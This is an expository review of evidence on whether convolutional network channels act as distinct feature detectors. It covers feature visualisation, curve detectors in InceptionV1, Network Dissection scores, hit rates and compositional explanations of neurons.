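# Do convolutional channels act as distinct feature detectors? The evidence, and the test by patching single channels

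## What a convolutional channel is, and what it would mean for it to detect a feature

A convolutional neural network is a machine-learning system, used mostly for images, that works in layers. Each layer takes in a stack of two-dimensional grids of numbers and computes a new stack, and the last layers turn the final stack into a decision, such as the name of the object in a photograph. The grids are called channels, or feature maps. In InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google researchers published in 2014, channel 379 of layer 3b takes high values where a photograph contains a curve at roughly one orientation, so *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata et al., 2020) describes it as a curve detector. A common assumption is that every channel detects its own feature, where a feature is any property of the input that the network represents, such as an edge, a dog's head, or the location of a goal.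 Whether this is true is an empirical question, but it is complicated to test because the assumption combines several claims, some of which could be true while others are false.

### How a layer computes its channels

A layer computes a channel with a filter, which is a small grid of weights. Suppose the filter is 3 by 3 and the input is a grey image. To get one output value, the network places the filter over a 3-by-3 patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel under it, and sums the nine products plus a constant called the bias. If every row of the filter is −1, 0, 1 and the bias is zero, a patch with a dark left column (0) and a bright right column (1) gives 3. The reverse patch gives −3, and a patch of uniform brightness gives 0. The network moves the filter across the image one pixel at a time, repeating the calculation with the same weights. The resulting grid is the channel,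 and its values are high along every boundary where the image changes from dark to bright, left to right.

A colour image consists of three grids, and the input to a later layer may consist of hundreds, so a filter in practice has a separate slice of weights for each input channel. LeCun, Kavukcuoglu and Farabet (2010), in *Convolutional Networks and Applications in Vision*, give the general formula. Written out for one position (p, q) of output channel j, it is

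y_j(p, q) = b_j + Σ_i Σ_(u,v) k_ij(u, v) · x_i(p + u, q + v)

where x_i is input channel i, k_ij is the slice of weights that connects it to output channel j, u and v run over the positions in the slice, and b_j is the bias. (Mathematicians flip the filter before sliding it. The network learns its weights anyway, so the flip makes no difference.)

Most modern networks then apply a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces every negative value with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The −3 in the example becomes 0, so the channel gives the same output for a bright-to-dark boundary as for a blank wall. A layer with 64 filters produces 64 such grids, or channels, so its output is a block of numbers with a height, a width and a depth of 64. Pooling layers often follow and shrink each grid by taking the average or maximum over small neighbourhoods.

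Each value in a channel depends only on a limited region of the original image, its receptive field, which grows with depth. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (Le Cun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) describes a network trained on zip code digits that is small enough to work this out by hand. Its first layer has four channels of 24 by 24 values, and each value depends on 5 by 5 pixels. Averaging over blocks of 2 by 2 extends that to 6 by 6. The next convolution also has 5-by-5 filters, but its neighbouring inputs lie two pixels apart, so each of its values depends on 14 by 14 pixels. A last round of averaging brings this to 16 by 16. The digits also fill 16 by 16 pixels, so a value in the last averaging layer can depend on an area as large as a whole digit, while a value in the first layer can register at most a stroke.

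Many networks since 2015 also have residual connections. A residual block applies a few convolutions to its input x to get F(x), then outputs x + F(x). The addition goes channel by channel, so channel 12 of the input is added to channel 12 of F(x). A channel can thus persist through a whole run of blocks, each of which adds something to it or leaves it unchanged, and its value late in the run is a sum of what several different filters computed. "The filter behind this channel" may then not refer to any one set of weights. Familiar kinds of detectors still seem to form in these networks. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay on reading algorithms off the weights of vision models, reports curve detectors in a residual network and in three older designs, though it calls this evidence anecdotal.

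### Filters, channels, activations and directions

A filter is a set of weights that stays fixed once training ends. It produces a grid of values, called a channel, that changes with every image. Each value in the grid is an activation. *Feature Visualization* (2017) writes the activation of channel z at position x, y as layer[x, y, z], and the whole channel as layer[:, :, z]. Other literature on vision models is looser and often uses "neuron" or "unit" to mean an entire channel. *Curve Detectors*, for example, calls channel 379 above a "neuron".

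Researchers have good reason to explain a channel as a whole, because all its activations come from the same weights. The filter therefore responds to the same patterns everywhere in the image, except at the edges, where it overlaps the border. Le Cun and colleagues' first layer has 2,304 activations but only four filters, so four explanations would cover them all. But a channel contains information about where the filter responded as well as how strongly, and treating the channel as one unit hides the location, which is what matters for some tasks.

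A direction is a weighted combination of the channels in a layer, for instance half of channel 3 plus half of channel 8 minus channel 20. A single channel is the special case in which only one weight is nonzero. Every filter in the next layer computes weighted sums over its input channels, so it can pick up a feature from a mixture just as it can from one channel. This alone gives no reason to expect features to line up with single channels.

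The ReLU gives some reason to treat single channels as special. Without it, one could replace a layer's channels with any invertible mixture of them, undo the mixture in the next layer's weights, and get exactly the same outputs, so no set of directions would be special. The ReLU breaks this symmetry because it acts on each channel separately, and cutting off negative values before mixing gives different numbers from cutting them off afterwards. Single channels therefore have a special role in the network's computation, but it doesn't follow that each one represents a distinct feature.

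### Where the assumption came from

The idea of one feature per map began in neuroscience, before the training method that convolutional networks now use. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single cells in the cat's visual cortex and in 1962 described two types, simple and complex. Simple cells fire for a line or edge at one orientation in one small part of the visual field, while complex cells tolerate some shift in its position.

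*Neocognitron* (Fukushima, 1980) describes a computer model built on this scheme. Its cells are arranged in "cell-planes", and all the cells in a plane have the same pattern of input connections, each centred on a different position. A cell-plane is what we now call a channel. The model learned without labels, through competition between cells. Whenever a pattern appeared, the learning rule compared cells in the same layer, across all its planes, that received input from roughly the same small area, and picked the one with the largest output. Each plane could have at most one winner. The winner's input connections were strengthened, the same change was made to every other cell in its plane, and planes without a winner stayed as they were. Fukushima concluded that each plane comes to respond to one feature and that no two planes can end up detecting the same one.

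In the test he reported, the network saw the digits 0 to 4 twenty times each. Each digit then activated exactly one cell in the last layer, and none of those cells responded to more than one digit. The network also worked with all ten digits, but only if he adjusted the parameters properly and presented the patterns skilfully. He attributed this difficulty to having too few planes (24 per layer).

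Le Cun and colleagues kept the planes but replaced the competition with back-propagation, which adjusts all the network's weights together to reduce the error at the output. They shared weights across positions, arguing that a feature detector that helps in one part of an image will probably help in others, partly because the distinguishing features of a distorted digit may be shifted slightly from their usual places. Sharing also greatly reduces the number of parameters to learn. Each first-layer channel has 576 activations but only 26 parameters (25 weights and a bias), whereas separate weights and biases for every position would have required 14,976. The whole network has 98,442 connections and 2,578 independent parameters.

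But the argument assumes that the filter is a feature detector. Weight sharing guarantees that the filter performs the same operation everywhere, but that operation can still respond to an odd mixture of things. Nothing in back-propagation rewards a channel for responding to one thing or stops two channels from learning the same thing. Fukushima's conclusion followed from a mechanism that his successors dropped. Cammarata and colleagues make a similar point about InceptionV1. It was trained only to sort images into categories, a task many steps removed from detecting curves, and they find it surprising that curve detectors emerged.

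Researchers continued to describe convolutional filters as feature detectors. LeCun and colleagues wrote in 2010 that each filter "detects a particular feature at every location on the input". Grosse's *CSC321 Lecture 11* introduces convolutional networks as a way to learn feature detectors that apply at all image locations. In the blog post *Feature Visualization* (2017), which announced an article of the same name, Google Research promised pictures of what every neuron in GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1) detects. But the article shows one channel that responds to two types of animal face and also to car bodies, and suggests that neurons are "not necessarily the right semantic units" for understanding a network.

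### Four claims in one

"Each channel is a distinct feature detector" can mean at least four things: that the channel responds to one feature and little else (selectivity), that the feature lies along this single channel rather than a mixture of channels (alignment), that later layers act on the channel's information about the feature (use), and that no other channel carries the same feature (exclusivity). This division is the report's own, as the literature has no agreed one. *Curve Detectors* has a different set of four, which leaves out use. Its "causality" (the channel responds to curves themselves, not to something that tends to accompany them) and "purity" (the channel has no second function) both belong under selectivity. "Generality" means that the channel responds to curves of many sizes, colours and textures, and "family" means that the curve channels together cover all orientations.

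People usually mean selectivity when they call a channel a "feature detector", and it is the only criterion the term strictly requires. The channel that responds to faces and car bodies, number 55 in layer 4e, is not selective. Olah and colleagues list its triggers as cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They argue that these share no hidden common property, and they call such a unit polysemantic. The channel may well meet the other criteria, since later layers could still use a channel that responds to three different things.

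The evidence on selectivity comes from images that researchers generate to activate a channel, photographs that activate it, drawings with controlled properties, and human labels. This evidence leaves room for judgement about how much else a channel can respond to and still count as a detector. Channel 379 fires in 11% of cases, mostly weakly, and the weak cases include many images in which a human labeller saw no curve. When Cammarata and colleagues weighted the cases by how much each contributes to the channel's average output, clear and imperfect curves made up 55%, which is less than the word "detector" suggests. They attribute the rest to labelling errors and noise, which is plausible because many of the images labelled as unrelated turned out to contain subtle curves.

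A channel can be selective without being aligned with the feature in question. Olah and colleagues report that InceptionV1 keeps one set of channels for left-facing dog heads and a mirrored set for right-facing ones over several layers, then forms channels that respond to both. A left-facing channel in the middle of this pathway can be perfectly selective for left-facing dog heads. But if the feature is "dog head", that channel misses half the cases, and the feature lies along a combination of left and right channels. Whether a channel is aligned therefore depends on which feature one names. Other combinations look much less natural. The same network has a channel for cars in layer 4c, and in the next layer it spreads the car feature over several channels that mainly respond to dogs, an example of what they call superposition. Looking at what excites a single channel can't establish alignment,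 because one also has to check whether another direction in the layer tracks the feature better.

Use concerns how a channel affects later layers and the network's decision. A channel that responded only to curves but had outgoing weights of zero would pass every test of selectivity, yet removing it would not change the network's decisions. Real cases are less extreme, but a channel can track a feature faithfully and still have little effect on the decision. The weights give some evidence of use. Olah and colleagues found that the units that curve detectors feed into are detectors of circles, spirals and curved surfaces, as one would expect if the network uses the curve detectors to detect curves. But weights between neighbouring layers show only how a channel could affect a decision. Measuring how much a particular decision depends on it requires intervening on the running network, either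 by removing the channel or by patching it, which means replacing its activations with those from another image.

Exclusivity is the strictest requirement, and a detector in the everyday sense doesn't need it; a smoke alarm is still a smoke alarm if there is another one in the next room. Exclusivity can also fail by degrees, as the ten curve channels in layer 3b show. When Cammarata and colleagues rotated the input, each channel faded gradually as the next one began to fire. None of the ten is therefore the only detector of curves. Each comes closer to being the only detector of curves at its own orientation, but neighbouring channels overlap.

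Exclusivity, meaning that only one channel carries the feature, matters mainly because it affects how experiments can be interpreted. If two channels carry the same feature and either would suffice, removing one changes little, and the result looks the same as if the network had never used that channel. To tell these cases apart, an experimenter has to search the other channels for the same feature or intervene on several channels at once.

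## What feature visualisation shows about a channel

Feature visualisation finds or generates the images that activate a channel most strongly. Researchers either search a collection of photographs or start from noise and adjust the pixels to raise the activation as far as they can. Both methods often produce pictures that are easy to name, such as an image full of curves or nine photographs of dogs' faces. But calling a channel a curve detector is a claim about its responses to all sorts of images, most of which activate it weakly or not at all, and these pictures show only what activates it most strongly.

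### Searching photographs

Researchers search photographs by running the trained network on a large set of images and recording the channel's highest activation in each image, along with its position. They then sort the images by that value and crop the top few to the receptive field of that position, since nothing outside it can affect the activation.

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, did this for an eight-layer classifier they trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs (1.3 million for training, in 1,000 categories). For each channel in a random subset, they displayed the nine strongest activations, each from a different validation image. The nine patches usually had something obvious in common. Layer 2 responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours, and layer 3 to textures such as mesh, or to text. Layer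 4 had channels for dog faces and birds' legs, and layer 5 had channels for whole objects, such as keyboards, in varied poses.

A patch also contains things that had nothing to do with the activation. Zeiler and Fergus therefore traced each activation back to the pixels with what they called a deconvolutional network. It sets every other activation in the layer to zero, then works backwards through the layers. At each layer, it puts pooled values back where the maxima had been, applies a ReLU, and applies the transposed filters. For one layer-5 channel, the nine patches seemed to have little in common. The images produced by this method showed the grass in the background, so it would have been wrong to name the channel after the objects in the foreground.

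Tracing back works on one photograph at a time, and different features often appear together in a photograph. *Curve Detectors* reports that many of the images that most strongly activate channel 379, the curve detector in layer 3b of InceptionV1, show clocks. A clock has a curved rim, so these photographs alone can't establish whether the channel detects curves or clocks.

### Generating an image

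Activation maximisation doesn't depend on a collection of photographs. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced it as an optimisation problem:

x* = arg max h(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

Here h(x) is the unit's activation for image x, ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values, and ρ is a constant. The weights stay fixed while the image changes. Without the constraint, a first-layer unit's activation would have no maximum, because the unit computes a weighted sum of pixels and doubling every pixel value doubles the sum. The best image for a first-layer unit under the constraint is proportional to its filter. For the 3-by-3 filter whose rows are each −1, 0, 1, this image has a dark left column and a bright right one, which is the edge the unit responds to.

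For deeper layers no such formula exists, so Erhan and colleagues searched for the maximum in steps. They started with an image of random values and computed the gradient, which measures how a small change in each pixel affects the activation. They adjusted the pixel values slightly in the direction that raised the activation, rescaled the image to the average norm of the dataset, and repeated this until the activation stopped growing. Most of nine random starts led to roughly the same pattern, which surprised them because the activation of a deep unit could easily have had many separate peaks. They also fed each unit's best pattern to the other units and found that it was mostly specific to the unit it was made for.

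But these networks were deep belief nets and stacked autoencoders, two older designs that learn without labels, rather than convolutional networks. The images were digits of 28 by 28 pixels and 12 by 12 patches of natural images. When Erhan and colleagues tried 20 by 20 patches of natural images, the runs no longer converged on a single pattern. They thought convolutional networks would probably still give good visualisations of large images, but the finding that one picture sums up a unit comes from very simple data.

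A channel has many activations, so one first has to combine them into a single number. The usual choice is the mean over positions:

J_z(x) = (1 / HW) Σ_(p,q) a_z(p, q)

where a_z(p, q) is the activation of channel z at position (p, q), and the channel has H rows and W columns. Each step replaces x with x + η ∂J_z/∂x, where η is a small step size. Because the mean rewards the preferred pattern at every position, the finished image tends to repeat it all over.

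### Keeping the image readable

The survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) states the general problem without constraining the image. Solving it in that form for a modern classifier gives an image full of noise and fine, meaningless patterns to which the channel responds strongly. *Feature Visualization* relates these patterns to adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool a classifier. The patterns seem to come partly from pooling and from convolutions that skip positions, both of which put checkerboard patterns into the gradient.

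Researchers suppress the noise with regularisers, which are constraints or penalties that favour natural-looking images. Some blur the image at every step or penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, though this also discourages real edges. Others shift, rotate and rescale the image at random before each step, so that only patterns that still activate the channel after these changes can build up. A third kind restricts the search to images that a separate generative network can produce. These images look the most photorealistic, but it can be unclear which parts come from the channel and which from the generator.

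Most of the images in *Feature Visualization* come from 2,560 optimisation steps with random shifts of up to 16 pixels, rescaling by up to 5% and rotations of up to 5 degrees. The optimiser adjusted spatial frequencies instead of individual pixels, with all frequencies scaled to equal energy. In theory this changes only the route to the maximum, but it reduced the fine patterns even without the other regularisers. *Feature Visualization* leaves open whether it should count as a regulariser too.

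The main argument for generating images is that it separates what makes a unit fire from what merely accompanies it. Olah and colleagues say that everything in the finished picture is there because it made the unit fire more. This is convincing for a lightly regularised image but less so for one from a generative network, which may add a dog's body to a dog's face because the two appear together in photographs. An unregularised image avoids this problem but is unreadable. A visualisation therefore shows what the channel responds to most among the kinds of image the researcher allowed.

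### The case for curve detectors

The best-documented example is the family of curve detectors in InceptionV1, partly because the researchers didn't rely on visualisation alone. Olah and colleagues give seven arguments that these channels detect curves:

1. Activation maximisation reliably produces curves.
2. The ImageNet photographs that activate a channel strongly contain curves at the expected orientation, while those that activate it moderately tend to contain flatter or tilted ones.
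3. Artificial drawings of curves activate the channel only near its preferred orientation, and straight lines and sharp corners don't activate it strongly.
4. When researchers rotate a photograph, one channel gradually stops firing and the next one starts.
5. The incoming weights make sense as a way to detect curves. For example, the weights from an earlier curve detector at the same orientation are strongly positive along the shape of the curve.
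6. The units that receive the channel's output detect shapes that involve curves, such as circles and spirals.
7. Researchers can set the weights by hand, following the same method, and get units that behave much like the originals.

*Curve Circuits* (2021) reports the comparison behind the last argument: the hand-made units approximate the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations.

These arguments are not fully independent. The fifth and sixth require knowing what the neighbouring units detect, and researchers learn much of that from visualisations and photographs of those units. The drawings in the third argument seem the most informative, because the experimenter controls what changes. In *Curve Detectors*, simple drawings of curves raised activations up to 24 standard deviations above the dataset average. Angles had a weaker effect, which grew as the experimenters rounded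 them into curves. The drawings also exposed a weakness, as barely visible changes in orientation or radius could shift the activation by several standard deviations.

Results like these also depend on using exactly the same network. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024), which uses similar drawings, reports that small errors in one normalisation layer of a common PyTorch copy of InceptionV1 significantly changed the model's behaviour.

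*'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network* provides some evidence from outside this group of researchers. It applied a model of how neurons in V4, a visual area of the brain, respond to the curvature of outlines to units in an image classifier, and found that the model describes some of them well. But the most effective natural images activated those units more strongly than simple shapes did, which suggests that the units respond to more than curvature.

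It is less clear how far the case extends to other channels. Cammarata and colleagues chose curves because they are easy to draw and because the detectors lie only a few layers above the pixels, and the ten channels still took months instead of the planned week. One layer later, channels are already harder to categorise. Channel 406 in layer 4a looks like a detector of upward-facing curves, but it also responds at two other angles. Photographs show that it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle, so *Curve Detectors* describes it instead as a detector of tilted circles in three dimensions. For features such as dog heads, Olah and colleagues consider a visualisation plus photographs quite a strong argument, because the visualisation establishes a cause and the photographs show how the channel behaves in practice and whether it also responds to something else. Some of the other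 tests take much more effort for such features, so there is usually less evidence for a typical deep channel than for channel 379.

### What a maximum leaves out

Suppose one channel activates at 10 for a curve and 0 for a car bonnet, while another activates at 10 for the curve and 9.9 for the bonnet. Activation maximisation produces an image of a curve for both, although only the first is selective for curves.

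One remedy is to look for several high points. In 2016, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune proposed multifaceted feature visualisation, which starts the optimisation from varied photographs so that different runs reach different "facets" of what a unit responds to. *Feature Visualization* describes this method as having had limited success, and instead optimises several images together with a penalty for similarity. For each image, it multiplies the activations of every pair of channels at each position and sums over positions to measure which channels are active together. The penalty grows as the sums for different images match more closely.

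Generating varied images changed the interpretation of channel 143 in layer 4a. A single image showed eyes and downward curves, like the top of a dog's head. The varied set included images without eyes and one with upward curves, which suggested that the channel mostly responds to fur texture. Photographs broadly confirmed this, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. For the curve detectors, the varied images were still all curves. This is good evidence that no unrelated stimulus excites them about as much, though one could still excite them half as much. The penalty used to make the images vary can also introduce features unrelated to the channel, again often eyes.

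Another problem is that the image for a polysemantic channel may show only one of its concepts, or blend several into a picture that is hard to interpret, as with a channel that responds to both digital clocks and cauliflower (Hesse, Fischer and colleagues, 2025, *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*).

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) make the general worry about maxima precise in a theorem. Suppose someone knows which images give a unit's lowest and highest activations, and what those activations are. For any new image, their error is at most half the range if they guess the midpoint. Geirhos and colleagues prove that no other method using this information guarantees a smaller error, even if the person also knows that the unit belongs to a neural network. Nor can the person reliably tell whether the new activation is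 nearer the top or the bottom of the range. Much like the car bonnet example, the proof uses the fact that for any function there is another with the same extremes but very different values elsewhere.

This is a worst-case result, and real channels may be better behaved. One way to find out is to test whether people can use visualisations to predict activations. Geirhos and colleagues note that the question about the top or bottom of the range resembles a task that Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues studied in 2021. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* found that people predicted activations better from natural images than from generated ones, which counts against treating the generated image as more informative. But predicting activations is different from finding their causes. Someone who had seen only the clocks that activate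 channel 379 might correctly predict that another clock will activate it, while wrongly believing that the channel detects clocks.

Geirhos and colleagues also investigated why people find some units easier to interpret than others. Their theory suggests that simpler functions should be easier to interpret, so they started from a photograph that strongly activated a unit and measured how much the optimisation path bent on its way to the generated image. Units whose paths were straighter at the start tended to score higher for interpretability in experiments with people (the rank correlation with bending was −0.36). Over all 512 steps, the correlation was −0.13 and no longer statistically significant. They call the evidence very preliminary.

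### Visualisations that mislead

Geirhos and colleagues also built networks in which the visualisation has no connection to what a unit normally does. Their first method uses the fact that images in an optimisation run look nothing like photographs. They trained a small classifier to tell the two apart, with 99.49% accuracy, and built it into the network, where its output controls two gates. When the input is a photograph, one gate passes on the unit's normal activation and the other is shut. During activation maximisation the gates switch, and the unit's output comes from a different filter, which the attacker can choose freely. They used this method to make a unit whose visualisation was the Mona Lisa. They then applied it to the whole last layer of InceptionV1, so that each unit's visualisation was that of a different unit. The network's accuracy barely changed (from 69.1% to 68.7%).

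Their second method adds extra filters to the network and needs no classifier. Visualisations usually drive a unit to much higher activations than any photograph does, so Geirhos and colleagues gave the added filters a bias so negative that they stay at zero for natural images and activate only at those extreme levels. All 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50, a common residual network, then had nearly identical visualisations, and the network's accuracy did not change.

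Someone sabotaged these networks, and nothing in ordinary training favours such circuits. Geirhos and colleagues think normal networks are unlikely to contain the second kind. The attacks matter most to an auditor inspecting a network that someone else trained.

For this reason they also tested an unmodified InceptionV1. They generated images for its last-layer units, each of which stands for one category, and compared how these images and real photographs of the same category activated the earlier layers. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same category and 0 is that between photographs of different categories. The score rose only in the last third of the network. In the first two thirds it was close to 0, and in many of those layers a generated crocodile was no more similar to photographs of crocodiles than photographs of flowers or pizza were.

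This is stronger evidence than the sabotage, but it also has limits. The experiment covered only last-layer units, which have the whole network beneath them, and a curve detector in layer 3b leaves far less room for two different routes to the same activation. Photographs of one category also share backgrounds, which may make them more similar to each other than to any image of the object alone. More importantly, the case for curve detectors also rests on photographs. Cammarata labelled over 800 of them from across channel 379's whole range of activation, which is the information that the theorem assumes is missing. Geirhos and colleagues still think visualisation can be useful, but their results mean that a generated image is best treated as a hypothesis about a channel, to check against photographs and drawings at many levels of activation.

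### Alignment, exclusivity and use

Even a thorough check of this kind mainly tests selectivity. Activation maximisation works for any direction in a layer, including a random mixture of channels, and *Feature Visualization* reports that random directions often give interpretable pictures, though less often than single channels do. An interpretable picture therefore doesn't establish alignment. That requires comparing directions, for instance by scoring how well each matches a labelled concept.

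Feature visualisation also can't show that only one channel detects a feature, because each visualisation describes a single channel. Feeding each channel's best image to all the others, as Erhan and colleagues did with their units, could reveal near-duplicates, but it could easily miss a feature that is also weakly represented across fifty other channels.

Activation maximisation doesn't show how the network uses a channel, because it takes into account only the part of the network between the pixels and the channel. Deleting everything after the channel would leave the picture unchanged. Geirhos and colleagues found an extreme case in an ordinary ResNet-50, where 156 channels (0.69%) were never active for any image in the ImageNet training set. The visualisations of these silent channels looked as rich as those of working ones. A search through photographs would reveal that these channels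 are silent, but it wouldn't reveal whether later layers ignore an active channel. Geirhos and colleagues also cite a neural network that Lehky and Sejnowski studied in 1988, in which some units looked like edge detectors judging by their inputs, but their outgoing connections showed that they helped determine whether a shaded surface was convex or concave.

In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square over photographs and watched how the classifier's output changed. They found that the most active channel didn't always respond to the part of the photograph that most affected the output. In a photograph of a car, the most active layer-5 channel responded to text on the car, but the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel. In another photograph, the most active channel responded to people's faces, while the classifier depended on the dog. Covering part of a photograph changes many channels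 at once, however, so the experiment can't determine how much the text channel contributed to the decision. Measuring that requires changing the channel while keeping the photograph the same.

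## Whether a channel matches a named concept better than other directions do

Labelled photographs allow a stricter test than pictures of a channel's strongest responses. If people have marked which pixels show a dog or a lamp, a program can compare those regions with the regions where a channel is active, in every photograph instead of only the nine with the strongest responses. It can also make the same comparison for a mixture of channels, to test whether a concept lies along one channel or some other direction.

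### Network Dissection

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, turned this comparison into an algorithm. They merged several labelled collections into one, called Broden, with about 60,000 images and labels for 1,197 concepts, which range from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes. Most labels mark individual pixels. The algorithm scores channel k against concept c in four steps:

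1. Run the network on every image and find the threshold T_k that the channel exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the whole dataset.
2. Enlarge each of the channel's grids to the size of the photograph, filling in the new values by interpolation, and mark the pixels where the value reaches T_k. These pixels form the mask M_k.
3. Count the pixels that lie both in M_k and in the labelled region L_c, and divide by the number that lie in at least one of them. This ratio is the intersection over union, IoU(k, c) = Σ |M_k ∩ L_c| / Σ |M_k ∪ L_c|, where the sums run over the images.
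4. Call the channel a detector of c if the IoU is above 0.04. If several concepts pass, keep the one with the highest score.

Suppose the dataset has only 20 photographs of 40 by 40 pixels, and each shows a bus that covers 100 pixels. Of the 32,000 pixels in total, 2,000 carry the label "bus". The threshold leaves about 160 pixels (0.5%) in the channel's mask. Say 120 of these lie on two of the buses and the other 40 on roads and buildings. The intersection is 120, the union is 160 + 2,000 − 120 = 2,040, and the IoU is 0.059. The channel passes as a bus detector even though it reached the threshold on only two of the 20 buses.

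*Net2Vec* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2018) found something similar in real networks. In individual photographs of dogs and trains, the best single channel often had no overlap with the object, in many cases because no activation passed the threshold. The dataset-wide score hides this because it adds up the pixels from all images before dividing.

The threshold also keeps scores low. In the bus example, a channel whose entire mask lay on buses would still score only 160/2,000 = 0.08. A low IoU can therefore mean that the channel matches the concept poorly, or only that the threshold excluded all but its strongest activations.

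Bau and colleagues checked their labels with paid raters, who saw 15 images with the most active regions highlighted and decided whether a phrase described most of them. The channels came from AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier with five convolutional layers. Among the channels that people could interpret, raters accepted 71% of the algorithm's labels in the last convolutional layer and 37% in the first. For labels written by people, the figures were 91% and 82%. Bau and colleagues attribute the algorithm's low figure in the first layer to a lack of suitable colours and textures in Broden. The raters saw only the strongest activations, so their agreement doesn't measure how many buses a bus detector misses.

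### Hits, misses and false alarms

The claim that channels detect objects predates Network Dissection. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) reported object detectors in a network trained only to classify scenes. They took the 60 images that activated a unit most strongly and called the unit a detector if more than 75% showed the same kind of thing. This percentage measures the unit's precision but not its hit rate, the share of all images of that kind that activate the unit above a given threshold.

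Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, measured both precision and hit rate on the 721,536 ImageNet photographs that AlexNet classified correctly. Their main example is unit 1199 in the first fully connected layer, where each unit produces one number per image instead of a grid. Of the 60 photographs that activated it most, 59 showed monarch butterflies, a precision of 0.98. But the dataset contained 1,241 photographs of monarchs, so the hit rate was 5%, and 72 of those photographs didn't activate the unit at all.

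That hit rate is a somewhat unfair measure of the unit, since a threshold that admits 60 images can't admit more than 60 monarchs. Gale and colleagues therefore also lowered the threshold for each unit until the first wrong image appeared. At that point, the best hidden unit they tested, another monarch unit, had detected only 8% of the monarchs. A single odd photograph can greatly lower this score, but the pattern was similar when they allowed 5% of the images to be wrong.

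They also looked for the threshold with the highest informedness, which is the hit rate plus the share of other images that stay below the threshold, minus 1. Unit 1199 reached 0.82 out of a possible 1, but over 99% of the images above that threshold were not monarchs. Much of this is because only about one photograph in 580 shows a monarch. A unit that caught 90% of the monarchs and let through 10% of the other images would have about 1,117 hits and 72,000 false alarms. So nobody could use unit 1199 alone to find monarchs, but it is more selective than the 99% figure suggests.

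The most relevant evidence on channels themselves comes from Gale and colleagues, who tested the channels that Network Dissection had labelled as bus detectors in three image classifiers (one version of VGG-16 and two of GoogLeNet). They ran the networks on 100,000 ImageNet photographs, 300 of which showed buses. No channel had more than 58 buses among the 100 images that activated it most, and nearly half had five or fewer. On average, every channel responded more strongly to buses than to other images. One of the two highest-scoring VGG-16 channels had a mean activation of 158 for buses and 15 for other images, but it was active for 49% of the other images as well as 99% of the buses.

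This comparison has weaknesses. ImageNet gives each photograph a single label, so a unit's response to a bus in the background of a street scene counts as a false alarm. Gale and colleagues also accept that the standard for an "object detector" is partly a matter of terminology. They consider it reasonable to require that, at some threshold, hits outnumber both misses and false alarms. They suggest that unit 1199 responds to some unknown feature that is more common in monarchs than in other categories. If so, it could still be a good detector of that feature. The evidence is strong against the names that researchers gave these units, but weaker against the claim that the units are selective.

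### Combinations of concepts

A channel could score badly because it responds to unrelated things, or because no single word in the label set describes what it responds to. Mu and Andreas (*Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, 2020) tried to separate these cases by describing channels with logical formulas. They studied the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, a small residual network trained to classify scenes. Their method keeps the overlap score and the 0.5% threshold, but builds the labelled region from several concepts joined by AND, OR and NOT. It starts with single concepts, then repeatedly extends the ten best formulas by one concept and keeps the ten best results.

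The mean IoU was 0.059 with single concepts and 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. For example, the best single label for channel 106 was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05, but a formula that joined baseball fields, tennis courts and similar places while excluding football fields scored 0.17. The channel seems to respond to sports fields in general, and Broden has no concept for those.

Mu and Andreas then inspected 128 channels and their formulas by hand. They judged that 88 of them (69%) had learned a meaningful combination and that the other 31% were polysemantic, firing for at least some unrelated concepts. For 50 of the 88, the words in the formula were clearly related, such as different kinds of towers. For another 28, the words looked unrelated but the image regions had something in common. For instance, "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" describes a channel that responds to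 vertical rails. The other ten responded to a narrower version of a concept, such as water that isn't blue.

These percentages depend on judgement, because someone has to decide whether a cradle and a fire escape share a feature. The rise in IoU is also weaker evidence than it looks, because long formulas include short ones as special cases, so adding concepts can hardly lower the best score. An OR can also combine unrelated things as easily as related ones. Even after the improvement, the mean IoU is only 0.099, which leaves most of the mismatch unexplained.

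Later work addresses several limits of the method. The original explains only a channel's highest activations, so La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, divide the activations into ranges and find a formula for each. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) points out that keeping only the ten best formulas at each step may discard the start of a better one, while checking every formula would take about 2.8 × 10^14 operations in Mu and Andreas's setting. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) replaces human labels with regions marked by another model, so that a user can add a missing concept such as "sports field", but the score also depends on how well that model marks regions.

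### Random directions and rotated channels

The scores so far are for single channels, so they don't show whether other directions in the same layer would match a concept as well. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) concluded that other directions would. Let φ(x) be the list of a layer's activations for image x. For a single unit i, they searched a set of held-out images for those with the highest φ(x) · e_i, where e_i is 1 for that unit and 0 for the rest. They then did the same for φ(x) · v, where v is a random direction. They ran this test first on a convolutional network trained on handwritten digits and then on AlexNet.

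Szegedy and colleagues found that the images that most strongly activated a random direction had as much in common as those that most strongly activated a single unit. For one random direction in the digit network, for example, the top images were 2s with a loop at the lower left. They concluded that there is "no distinction" between single high-level units and random combinations of them, and that the semantic information lies in the space as a whole. They supported this with rows of example images and did not report a numerical score.

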